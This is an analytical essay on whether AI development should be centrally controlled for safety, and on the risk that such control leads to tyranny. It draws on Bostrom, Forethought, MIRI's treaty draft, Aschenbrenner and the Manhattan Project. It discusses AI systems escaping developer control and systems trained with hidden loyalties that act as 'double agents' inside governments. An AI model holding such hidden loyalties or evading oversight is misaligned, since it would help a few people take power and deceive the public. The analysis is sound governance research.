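# Centralized control of AI for safety and the danger of tyranny

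## Two dangers with opposite remedies

Centralized control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a single authority, usually a national government or an international body, builds the most capable AI systems, decides what other developers may build, or watches for people who build or use AI in forbidden ways. Its advocates want it mainly for safety. Many expect AI to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at nearly all mental work, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. Such systems could help a small group make a biological weapon or could escape their developers' control, and one reckless developer might cause a catastrophe. Critics reply that an authority strong enough to prevent this could also escape correction by courts, legislatures and voters.

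People who fear a reckless developer want fewer groups to have the technology, while people who fear that a central controller would abuse its power want more. Many people fear both dangers, which are hard to compare. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge Western AI development into one project, concludes that the answer is very unclear. Its tentative best guess is that merging is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power.

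### Many developers, one disaster

Suppose that n developers can each build a dangerous system, and that over some period each has a probability p of doing something disastrous with it, independently of the others. One developer refrains with probability 1 − p. All of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one commits the disastrous act is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten developers and a p of 5%, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one does not is about 40%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows p. But a risk that looks tolerable for one developer grows quickly across many, and with a hundred developers the total passes 99%. A regulator who kept all ten developers would have to cut each one's risk to about 0.5% to bring the total down to 5%. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher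 Nick Bostrom bases a case for surveillance and global governance on an extreme version of this problem, in which a few people among billions would destroy civilization even if they would suffer badly for it.

The formula oversimplifies in important ways. Real developers copy one another's methods, and if all ten relied on the same faulty safety technique, they would tend to fail together or not at all, which would pull the chance of at least one failure back toward 5%. The value of p also changes with n. Competition tempts developers to neglect safety in order to move first, but Forethought points out that competitors also scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Finally, the formula assumes that the damage from each disastrous act is irreparable. If ten developers had comparable systems, the others might contain the damage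 one of them caused, which seems more plausible for a cyberattack than for an engineered pandemic.

The same arithmetic applies to one controller over time. If a government has a 5% chance of abusing its monopoly in each term of office, and the terms are independent, it has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten terms. This is as much reason for alarm as the earlier 40% risk, unless other people can still reverse the abuse once it begins.

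### What restrains a controller

Constitutions try to keep abuses reversible through checks and balances, arrangements in which separate bodies can block, expose or remove one another. The classic argument for them is James Madison's *The Federalist 51*, an essay of February 1788 in defense of the proposed US Constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written it, but the internal evidence points to Madison.)

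Madison argues that because outside limits on the branches of government had proved inadequate, the branches must check one another. Each needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others and should not depend on them for pay. Each also needs "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist when another branch encroaches. Madison does not count on good character to supply those motives: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." An official who defends the powers of the office out of vanity or self-interest still protects the public.

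People who oversee AI need both the means and the motive to act. An inspector who sees a dangerous experiment has a motive to stop it but may
 lack the power to do so. A board member who owes their seat to the executive under review has little motive to use the power they have.

Madison's essay offers some support to each side of the AI dispute. He argues that a government must first be able to control the governed, and then be obliged to control itself. A society where a stronger faction can freely oppress a weaker one is, he writes, as much in anarchy as a state of nature. But he calls a guardian placed above society, independent of the majority, a "precarious security", because it may side with the oppressors or turn against everyone. He prefers to divide power between the states and the federal government, divide it again within each, and rely on a large country having too many interests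 for any one to dominate. A safety authority that answers to nobody because its task is considered too important for politics would be the kind of guardian Madison distrusted.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies the scheme to AI. It treats certain AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes that the four check one another. An AI system probably could not check the company or government that trained it. Its owner can retrain it, so it would lack what Madison called a will of its own.

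### When nobody has to obey

Constitutions are written on the assumption that rulers need other people, and formal checks depend on that need. *Liberty by Design* (2025), a book-length essay on governing automated institutions, calls the resulting restraints "implicit guardrails." Most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can attempt. Employees can decline an unlawful task, or carry it out and then alert the public. If enough people walk out, the institution stops working. These restraints don't appear in an organization chart, and they weaken as machines take over the work.

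*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that Forethought published in April 2025, describes how the change could end in a seizure of power. The most basic mechanism it describes is that AI replaces human cooperation. Until now, a would-be dictator has needed soldiers to take the capital and officials to run the country afterwards. If AI systems can do both jobs, and have been trained to obey whoever heads the institution, the would-be dictator no longer has to persuade anyone.

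AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Someone who controls training could build a system that appears to serve its users and the law while it advances one person's interests. An army or a ministry might then adopt the system without knowing this. Finding the hidden loyalty depends on outsiders with the skill to examine the system, and Forethought argues that a single national project would leave fewer of them.

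The remaining mechanism is exclusive access. A small group that keeps the best systems for itself could use them for weapons design, strategy and hacking against opponents who have only weaker ones. A monopolist has much less reason to sell its best systems than companies that compete for customers do.

These arguments are about what could happen, and their strength depends on how far armies and governments automate. Safeguards might weaken them. *Liberty by Design* proposes giving legislatures and courts their own AI so that their oversight keeps pace with the executive's AI. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened conscripts do. But whoever holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can try to train the refusal away, which nobody can do to a whole army of people at once.

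### Development, permission and surveillance

"Centralization" can mean several different things here, and an argument against one may not touch the others.

Under central development, a single project builds the most advanced AI, as in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of a government AGI project. Under central permission, one authority decides what several developers may train or release, as with the US government's control over model releases in 2026. Under central surveillance, one authority watches people or computers to stop forbidden acts, as in Bostrom's proposal. In the formula, central development reduces n, while central permission leaves several developers in place and is meant to lower p. Central surveillance can leave many people with the dangerous ability and is meant to catch each attempt before it succeeds.

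Forethought's case against merging Western AI companies into a single project shows why the distinction matters. A merger would end racing between those companies, but might prompt China to speed up. It would leave fewer systems to defend against theft, but would probably attract more serious thieves. It would also remove rivals with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice, and would tie the remaining project closely to the government. The project's designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access. Forethought objects that the people in charge could reverse these policies, whereas rival companies limit one another because each is trying to survive.

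Most of this has little force against central permission, because the rivals still exist and keep their own staff and model weights. But a licensing authority can still delay a critic's model, favor a friendly company, or give itself exclusive access to a system by forbidding it to everyone else. A surveillance authority can be dangerous without owning an AI laboratory, because it learns what journalists and opposition parties are planning.

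A proposal for one kind of centralization tends to need parts of another to work. A licensing rule has little effect unless someone can detect unlicensed training, and a sole project stays that way only if the state forbids or outpaces the others. A fair assessment of the proposal has to count those added parts too.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has already centralized the development of a technology against a feared rival, in the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The project also tested how well Congress could check such a program through its control of money.

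General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, let people know only what their own jobs required. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, he applied this rule to members of Congress too. At first, the project's money came from funds that Congress had voted to the Army under a general heading. The War Department briefed congressional leaders only when it expected to need at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year. It briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators in June. They came from both parties, so the executive did not escape congressional oversight entirely. But they promised secrecy and kept the "vast majority" of their colleagues ignorant for the rest of the year.

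Robert Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) describes the strain from inside the War Department, where he was Under Secretary. He wrote it in February, when the Manhattan Project employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion. The department had already refused to let the Truman Committee, which investigated waste in the war effort, visit the site in Washington State. (Harry Truman learned what the project was only after becoming president that April.) Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the Appropriations Committee, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he believed would satisfy him "for the time being".

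Engel had what Madison asked for, a vote on the money and a strong motive to use it. This got him a two-day tour of the Tennessee plant in May, two months before the first bomb test. Groves guided him and four other House members on the tour, and they came home ready to support the budget.

Secrecy also weakened the workers' check on the project, because most of them did not know what their plant was making and so could not refuse to make it. But the workforce was so large that word of the project got out. Patterson noted that members of Congress had heard a good deal about it from their constituents. An AI project that automated most of its staff's work would set off far fewer rumors.

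The secrecy also did not fully serve its purpose. Steven Aftergood (2014) reports more than 1,500 leak investigations during the Manhattan Project, and Bostrom notes that spies inside it helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb. Soviet intelligence learned more about the project than most of Congress did. Aftergood also sees the project as the template for later secret programs, with their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

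*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the United States' postwar proposal to centralize atomic energy internationally for lessons about controlling powerful technologies, including AI. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 recommended an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most major areas of the field. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a former Manhattan Project site, the report rated inspection and policing poorly as methods of control and recommended instead that the authority own all fissile material, from which bombs are made. Bernard Baruch, who took the plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. Time magazine's summary of the Baruch Plan lists control of all atomic detonations, licensing of all other atomic activities, and an international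 inspection team. The plan would have given one body the nuclear equivalents of central development, permission and surveillance.

The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts how the plan failed. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards, and refused to give up the veto. The United States would not surrender its bombs until controls were in place. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on December 31, 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had no real chance of adoption.

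The dispute over the veto was about who could check the controller. A great power with a veto could break the rules and block its own punishment, but without one the Soviet Union would have had little protection in an organization where, as the Department of Energy notes, most members of the General Assembly were more closely aligned with the United States. A better design might still not have saved the plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. It already had a large atomic program, and it tested its first bomb in 1949.

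## Bostrom's case for surveillance and global governance

The Soviet Union needed a large state program to build its bomb because a nuclear weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. Bostrom bases his argument on the possibility that some future weapon will be easy to make.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put back a ball it has drawn.

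Bostrom illustrates a black ball by rewriting the history of Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose Szilard had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the government closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason, and some would guess right. Even if the government banned glass, pieces of it would remain everywhere. The optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, no electricity, police raids on private homes and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

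### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes this story. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose the act.
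- The world has limited capacity for global governance, so it has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people (1.2 billion out of 8 billion) or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

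Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, which he illustrates with "easy nukes", individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. The more damage one attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still create a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but civilization would probably fall within a few years if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions.

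In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. An example is a nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first escapes retaliation. Type-2b involves a great many people who each do slight damage, as in a much worse version of global warming. Type-0 is an accident that even well-coordinated, reasonably careful people would walk into. (In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.)

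AI could create more than one type of vulnerability. A system that helped amateurs make a biological weapon would create a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom places the race to build superintelligence under Type-2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Surveillance of citizens does little to prevent such a race. He also suggests that better domestic control could make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

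### Why he finds milder remedies insufficient

Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and Bostrom thinks it would itself be a catastrophe. He favors slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but if attack stays easier than defense, this only delays the danger. Censorship fails once other scientists rediscover the suppressed information. Controls on materials fail when the ingredients are widely available, and the threat of punishment does not deter people who accept their own destruction.

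Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a new technology. It might take one or many thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the group shrinks it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it would prevent catastrophe in about 10% of cases if the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, and in about 5% if it spans six.

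This leaves preventive policing and global governance, and some black balls would require both. If a single malicious act could start a pandemic that killed billions, one state that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else, and some authority would have to compel it to do so. Bostrom adds that his hypothesis doesn't require this authority to be legitimate. A superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on the rest of the world would suffice, whereas the Baruch Plan would have rested on a treaty.

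### The High-tech Panopticon

To illustrate intensive preventive policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", deliberately using Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a "patriot monitoring station" reviews the feed and may question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only where other sensors cover them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigation requires them.

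Bostrom suggests that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people that comes to $1.12 trillion, which is under 1% only if world GDP exceeds $112 trillion. When the paper appeared, world GDP was below that level at market exchange rates and above it at purchasing-power rates, which adjust for lower prices in poor countries. Market rates seem better for estimating the cost of cameras and computing, which countries buy at world prices, and purchasing-power rates for the wages of local officers. The total is near 1% either way, but the $140 is an assumption with no breakdown. Poor countries would also struggle to pay that much per person, and rich countries that paid for them would probably want a say in how the system ran.

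Errors look like a bigger problem than cost. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At exactly one in a million, a population of 8 billion contains 8,000 plotters. If the software identified all of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, ten times lower.

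In the Panopticon, officers would first review each flag, which should clear most of the innocent people. But they would have 8 million flags to review, and software that runs continuously would keep producing new false alarms. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce false alarms but let more plotters through. A system that catches 99.9% of the 8,000 plotters would still miss eight. Civilization could survive the destruction of eight cities, but probably not eight releases of a pathogen that can kill billions.

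### A reason in favor, with large concessions

Bostrom offers a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that counts in their favor but that other considerations may outweigh. Its strength, he writes, is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He gives "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, though critics often treat the Panopticon as his recommendation.

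The misreading is understandable. The paper appeared in a policy journal and opens with policy implications, one of which is that a general defense against inventions like easy nukes would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Bostrom also spends little space on the downsides, which he considers already well known.

Those he does mention are serious. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. A world government would be a "single point of failure", because a harmful ideology or special interest that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In a note he imagines an AI police force that suppresses all resistance and robots that replace workers, which would remove two restraints on a ruler willing to kill much of the population. This is the same loss of dependence on human cooperation that worries Forethought. (He adds that such a ruler might also have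 less reason to kill, being both secure and rich.)

Bostrom concedes that a reliable Panopticon would take many years to build, while the warning before a black ball could be as short as hours or days. He therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to put the system to full use.

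Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" as a safeguard. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymized feed, and the authorities receive the full version only if at least 10 of them think it deserves investigation. As with Madison's separate branches, the people who can refuse permission would need independence and a motive to use it. The government must also be unable to rewrite the software. Randomly chosen citizens would be hard to bribe in advance, but in the weeks after an attack on a city they might approve almost anything. Bostrom leaves open how likely the safeguard is to work.

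He also argues that a careful early project might lower the risk of tyranny by preempting a hasty one begun in a crisis. Let c be the chance that the careful system leads to tyranny, h the chance that a crisis system would, and q the chance that a government would otherwise build a crisis system. The early project lowers the risk only if

c < q × h

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system of surveillance and global governance will be built hastily in a crisis, and a 50% chance that such a system would end in tyranny. Building one carefully beforehand would then lower the overall risk of tyranny only if its own risk were below 10%. Nobody knows the real probabilities. Bostrom thinks that even a net increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting for the system's protection against catastrophe.

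### Objections

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He objected that anyone who looks for new reasons in favor of governance should also look for new reasons against it. He doubted that small groups are becoming more destructive, because he had yet to see a data series showing it. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by lethality per dollar and found the AK-47 rifle roughly equal to nuclear weapons.

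The lack of a trend is a reason to assign the hypothesis a lower probability, which by Bostrom's own account weakens the case for surveillance in proportion. It does not refute the hypothesis, since a single discovery could end that pattern. Hanson also worries about making policy from extreme cases. It is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against one that calls for less.

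Another problem is that a state able to prevent a catastrophe may not do so. Many governments subsidize fossil fuels despite the harm, though they have the power to stop. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution to an arms race "becomes trivial", because the authority can forbid the weapons. But its leaders might want dangerous technology for themselves, to put down rebellions and stay ahead of challengers. Bostrom mentions that a global institution could keep its own nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to break away.

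Protective technology, such as cheap vaccines and good masks, might make the surveillance unnecessary by limiting an engineered pandemic. The reply is that a disease they could contain in time would not be a black ball, and that inventing a vaccine is much quicker than getting it to billions of people. But under this definition, people can confidently identify a black ball only after seeing its effects, and an authority would have to identify it beforehand.

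Bostrom wants this power used only to suppress acts that an overwhelming majority strongly opposes. The majority would need to know what it was opposing, but in the Szilard story the government cannot explain its ban without giving away the secret. A few officials would have to classify the technology and ask everyone else to trust them. Bostrom notes that *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published hydrogen-bomb secrets in the late 1970s partly to protest this kind of power. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, objected to letting a few designated experts declare topics off-limits.

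In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that researchers map the space of possible technologies in advance so they can find and avoid the dangerous branches. A good map would make the classification less arbitrary and give outsiders something to check. But it would also help anyone looking for a black ball, so its makers would probably keep the most important parts secret.

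Surveillance might also enlarge the apocalyptic residual. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule does this by driving some people to hate humanity. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the size of the effect is unknown. By Bostrom's reasoning, it would have to be large to matter much. If halving the residual lowers the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly small amount.

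### Watching chips instead of everyone

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialized chips, which are far easier to find than glass and batteries. A controller might therefore be able to watch the chips and leave most people alone. This is the main idea of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit.

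They measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took, would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week for 10^22 operations and about two years for 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be a poor way to evade the ban.

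An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the scheme. Both must agree to any new measure, and either can veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work. Each controller would have a rival with its own intelligence agencies and a strong motive to catch cheating, a check the Panopticon lacks. But the draft also revives the dispute over the veto that divided the powers in 1946. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires consensus on the Council, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory.

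The plan by Scher and colleagues would also require monitoring some people. They propose to ban research that makes AI training more efficient, and to enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors inside selected organizations. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. Their plan would prohibit training above a threshold 100 times higher than the one at which monitoring begins. Without the research ban, efficiency gains would close that gap in a little over four years, and anyone could then train the equivalent of a prohibited model without oversight. Eventually a consumer computer would be enough, and they think it would be wrong to monitor consumer computers.

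For most people, the narrower target answers the privacy objection. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers at the top AI companies at around 5,000 and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% among 70,000 people produces 70 mistaken suspects, few enough for a court or a newspaper to examine one by one. But the target might not stay this narrow. Scher and colleagues focus on training because they judged in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence themselves. Once models can, inspectors will also have to know what people use them for.

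The objection that governments could abuse centralized chips and the tracking of researchers is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They also add protections for whistleblowers, including asylum abroad. But the technical body could redefine forbidden research and grant exceptions to the training limits, subject only to the Council's veto. The draft also allows mechanisms for the Council to switch off chips remotely. The two governments might well restrain each other while they remain rivals, but if they agreed to exempt their own projects, or to count a critic's work as dangerous research, no other member could overrule them.

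## Aschenbrenner's government AGI project and its critics

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would stop the American and Chinese governments from racing to superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the US government to lead that race and thinks it should. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecasts that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project", which he calls The Project. He expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, to be underway by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

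### The forecast

Aschenbrenner expects officials to do too little for years and then to act very fast. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when Congress responded to Covid within weeks by appropriating more than 10% of GDP. The trigger might be an AI system that helps a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading AI companies. The companies would then merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and electric power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

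Aschenbrenner imagines that the project could be a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers, without nationalization, perhaps through defense contracts like those of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The government would keep the military uses for itself, and the companies would later sell civilian ones, much as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner. He concedes that this would give companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since they make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one.

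Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", but he argues that a government AGI project, which he calls The Project, is the only sane option. These claims need different evidence, because a government could take over AI development and do it badly. His forecast might also help bring about the project. Fortune (2025) quotes Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, as saying he thought some general would read the essays and decide to act.

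Several of his other forecasts have come true. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article crediting him with predicting that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defense budget, and that AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. But by December 2026 the leading companies had not merged, though the government had begun to control which models they could release, and President Trump had said that it might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that the same administration authorized 70,000 advanced chips for companies in the Persian Gulf in November 2025, although Aschenbrenner had warned against building AI clusters there.

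The forecast still has until the end of 2028, and its wording makes it hard to test. If the government closely supervised several competing defense contractors, Aschenbrenner could fairly call that "some form" of government project, even though the contractors had not merged.

In *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, Anton Leicht doubts the timing of the project, because Aschenbrenner expects AGI to turn into superintelligence in less than a year. Early AGI would probably not alarm the government, and waiting for more advanced systems would leave too little time to assemble so large a project, so officials would have to recognize the need in a narrow window between the two. Leicht also thinks companies might stop investing in something the government will take away, or hide their progress to prevent a takeover. Companies have spent heavily since then, which counts against the worry about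 investment. Concealment remains a real drawback of threatening a merger, because safety regulators also need companies to be honest about what their models can do.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's note on merging Western AI projects (December 2024, updated March 2025) that centralization is not inevitable. Rising costs favor fewer projects, but not necessarily one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both still make money. The government can protect national security through contracts with several firms. If one company pulled far ahead, regulators could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation.

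### Security, safety and the race with China

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone almost justifies The Project. He expects Chinese intelligence to make stealing the weights its top priority, and doubts any private company could resist it alone. The researchers would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and the data centers would need physical protection that only a government can provide. This argument supports government help with security but does not show that the companies must merge, since the same agencies could guard three companies' data centers, at greater expense.

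His safety argument depends more directly on a merger. Suppose tests of a new system give ambiguous results, and delaying the next training run by three months would make them clearer. A company with close rivals might not dare to wait, but a single Western project could use some of its lead over China to do so. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow, because he expects a year in which the situation changes every week and leaders must make life-or-death decisions on poor evidence. But if events move too fast for regulators, they will probably also move too fast for Congress and the courts, which are supposed to oversee The Project, and its leaders will decide alone.

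Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to use its lead over China to set up and, if necessary, enforce a nonproliferation regime. Other countries would receive a share of the peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects and accepting limits on dangerous uses. The centralized American project would thus give the United States some control over what AI other countries could develop and how they could use it.

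He also thinks that if the government is going to take over, it should start early, because building a competent project takes years. This resembles Bostrom's argument for preparing surveillance before a crisis. A strategy from the research organization RAND, which Clark (2026) summarizes in *Import AI 473*, instead recommends handling the uncertainty by spending money now to keep several options open, including emergency plans for a crisis.

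### The chain of command

Aschenbrenner's answer to the fear of tyranny is that private development would be more dangerous. He expects superintelligence to be, at first, the most powerful military weapon in existence, and democratic societies have decided that governments should control the military. If companies build it by themselves, he finds it "quite plausible" that a chief executive could overthrow the US government. A rogue employee might also do great harm, because the companies have poor internal controls. He puts no faith in their special governance structures, which "collapsed the first time they were tested." (He presumably means OpenAI's nonprofit board, which fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.)

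Aschenbrenner also argues that the government has long had the means of tyranny. The US military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country or seize power. He says it has been restrained by courts, laws, checks and balances, and generals who would refuse illegal orders, and that these safeguards have lasted for hundreds of years. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century statesman who trusted long-tested institutions over newly designed ones. He adds that no one tries to restrain a nuclear-armed government by giving private companies nuclear weapons.

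This is a good argument against trusting chief executives but a weaker defense of The Project, because those institutions' record comes from governments that needed people to carry out orders. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner says a chief executive's coup would not require employees' help, since AI would have replaced most of them. But the government would take over the same automated laboratory. He also expects superintelligence to force the United States to replace its arsenal wholesale, which would probably leave fewer soldiers in a position to refuse an order. The nuclear comparison has a similar weakness, since a president could use superintelligence, but not nuclear weapons, to arrest opponents or run a ministry.

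Aschenbrenner briefly names some checks. Congress would have a role because The Project would need its money, and he suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. He also wants to avoid repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Confirmation lets senators reject a bad candidate but gives them little control over what the official does later. Congress's control of the budget would also matter less if The Project could support itself by selling AI services.

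The remaining check is an alliance of democracies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea. Aschenbrenner's model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use nuclear weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. But Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948, before it had a bomb of its own. An ally that contributes chips or scientists will have less influence once the project no longer needs them.

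Aschenbrenner says perhaps the most important open question is whether The Project will be competent, which includes how its checks and balances would work. He admits that "scarcely any attention" has gone into answering it.

### The power of private companies

Others share Aschenbrenner's worry about companies but propose different remedies. Ajeya Cotra notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that the top few AI companies are within months of one another. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. At ten times the normal pace, for example, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years of ordinary progress. The police and the army might then depend on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double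 agents. The company might instead keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons.

Keeping several companies equally capable would prevent this, but Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves each less time to make its AI safe. She would instead require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The first rule would end exclusive access but also spread any dangerous abilities those models had. A third party would need to verify compliance with both rules. An inspector appointed by the government would be more credible when checking a private company than when checking the government itself.

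Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public suggests how few people might control a leading company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide and is held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. Ordinary shareholders can never have more than 49.9%, and Anthropic warns in the filing that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. A separate trust with five seats elects a majority of the board. Citizens elect neither the founders nor the trustees, though the two groups can restrain each other to some extent, and the founders' share follows the public shareholders' votes if most of the founders cannot agree.

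Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to control political power. A chief executive could outwit the board, or ignore it once AGI exists. Even so, the paper considers a private company less likely than a government project to become a de facto world government. The company's own government starts with far more force than the company, can monitor it, and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. The Project would have no such overseer at home. This oversight is a substantial advantage of private development, provided the government notices the danger before the company's lead becomes decisive.

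### One project or several

Forethought compares one Western project with several in terms of racing, concentration of power and security.

The merged project's effect on racing depends largely on the size of the American lead over China. Pooling Western chips could lengthen that lead, which would leave more time to pause when AI begins to surpass people. But bureaucracy and lost innovation could slow the project, and China might respond by centralizing its own efforts or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause, however large its lead.

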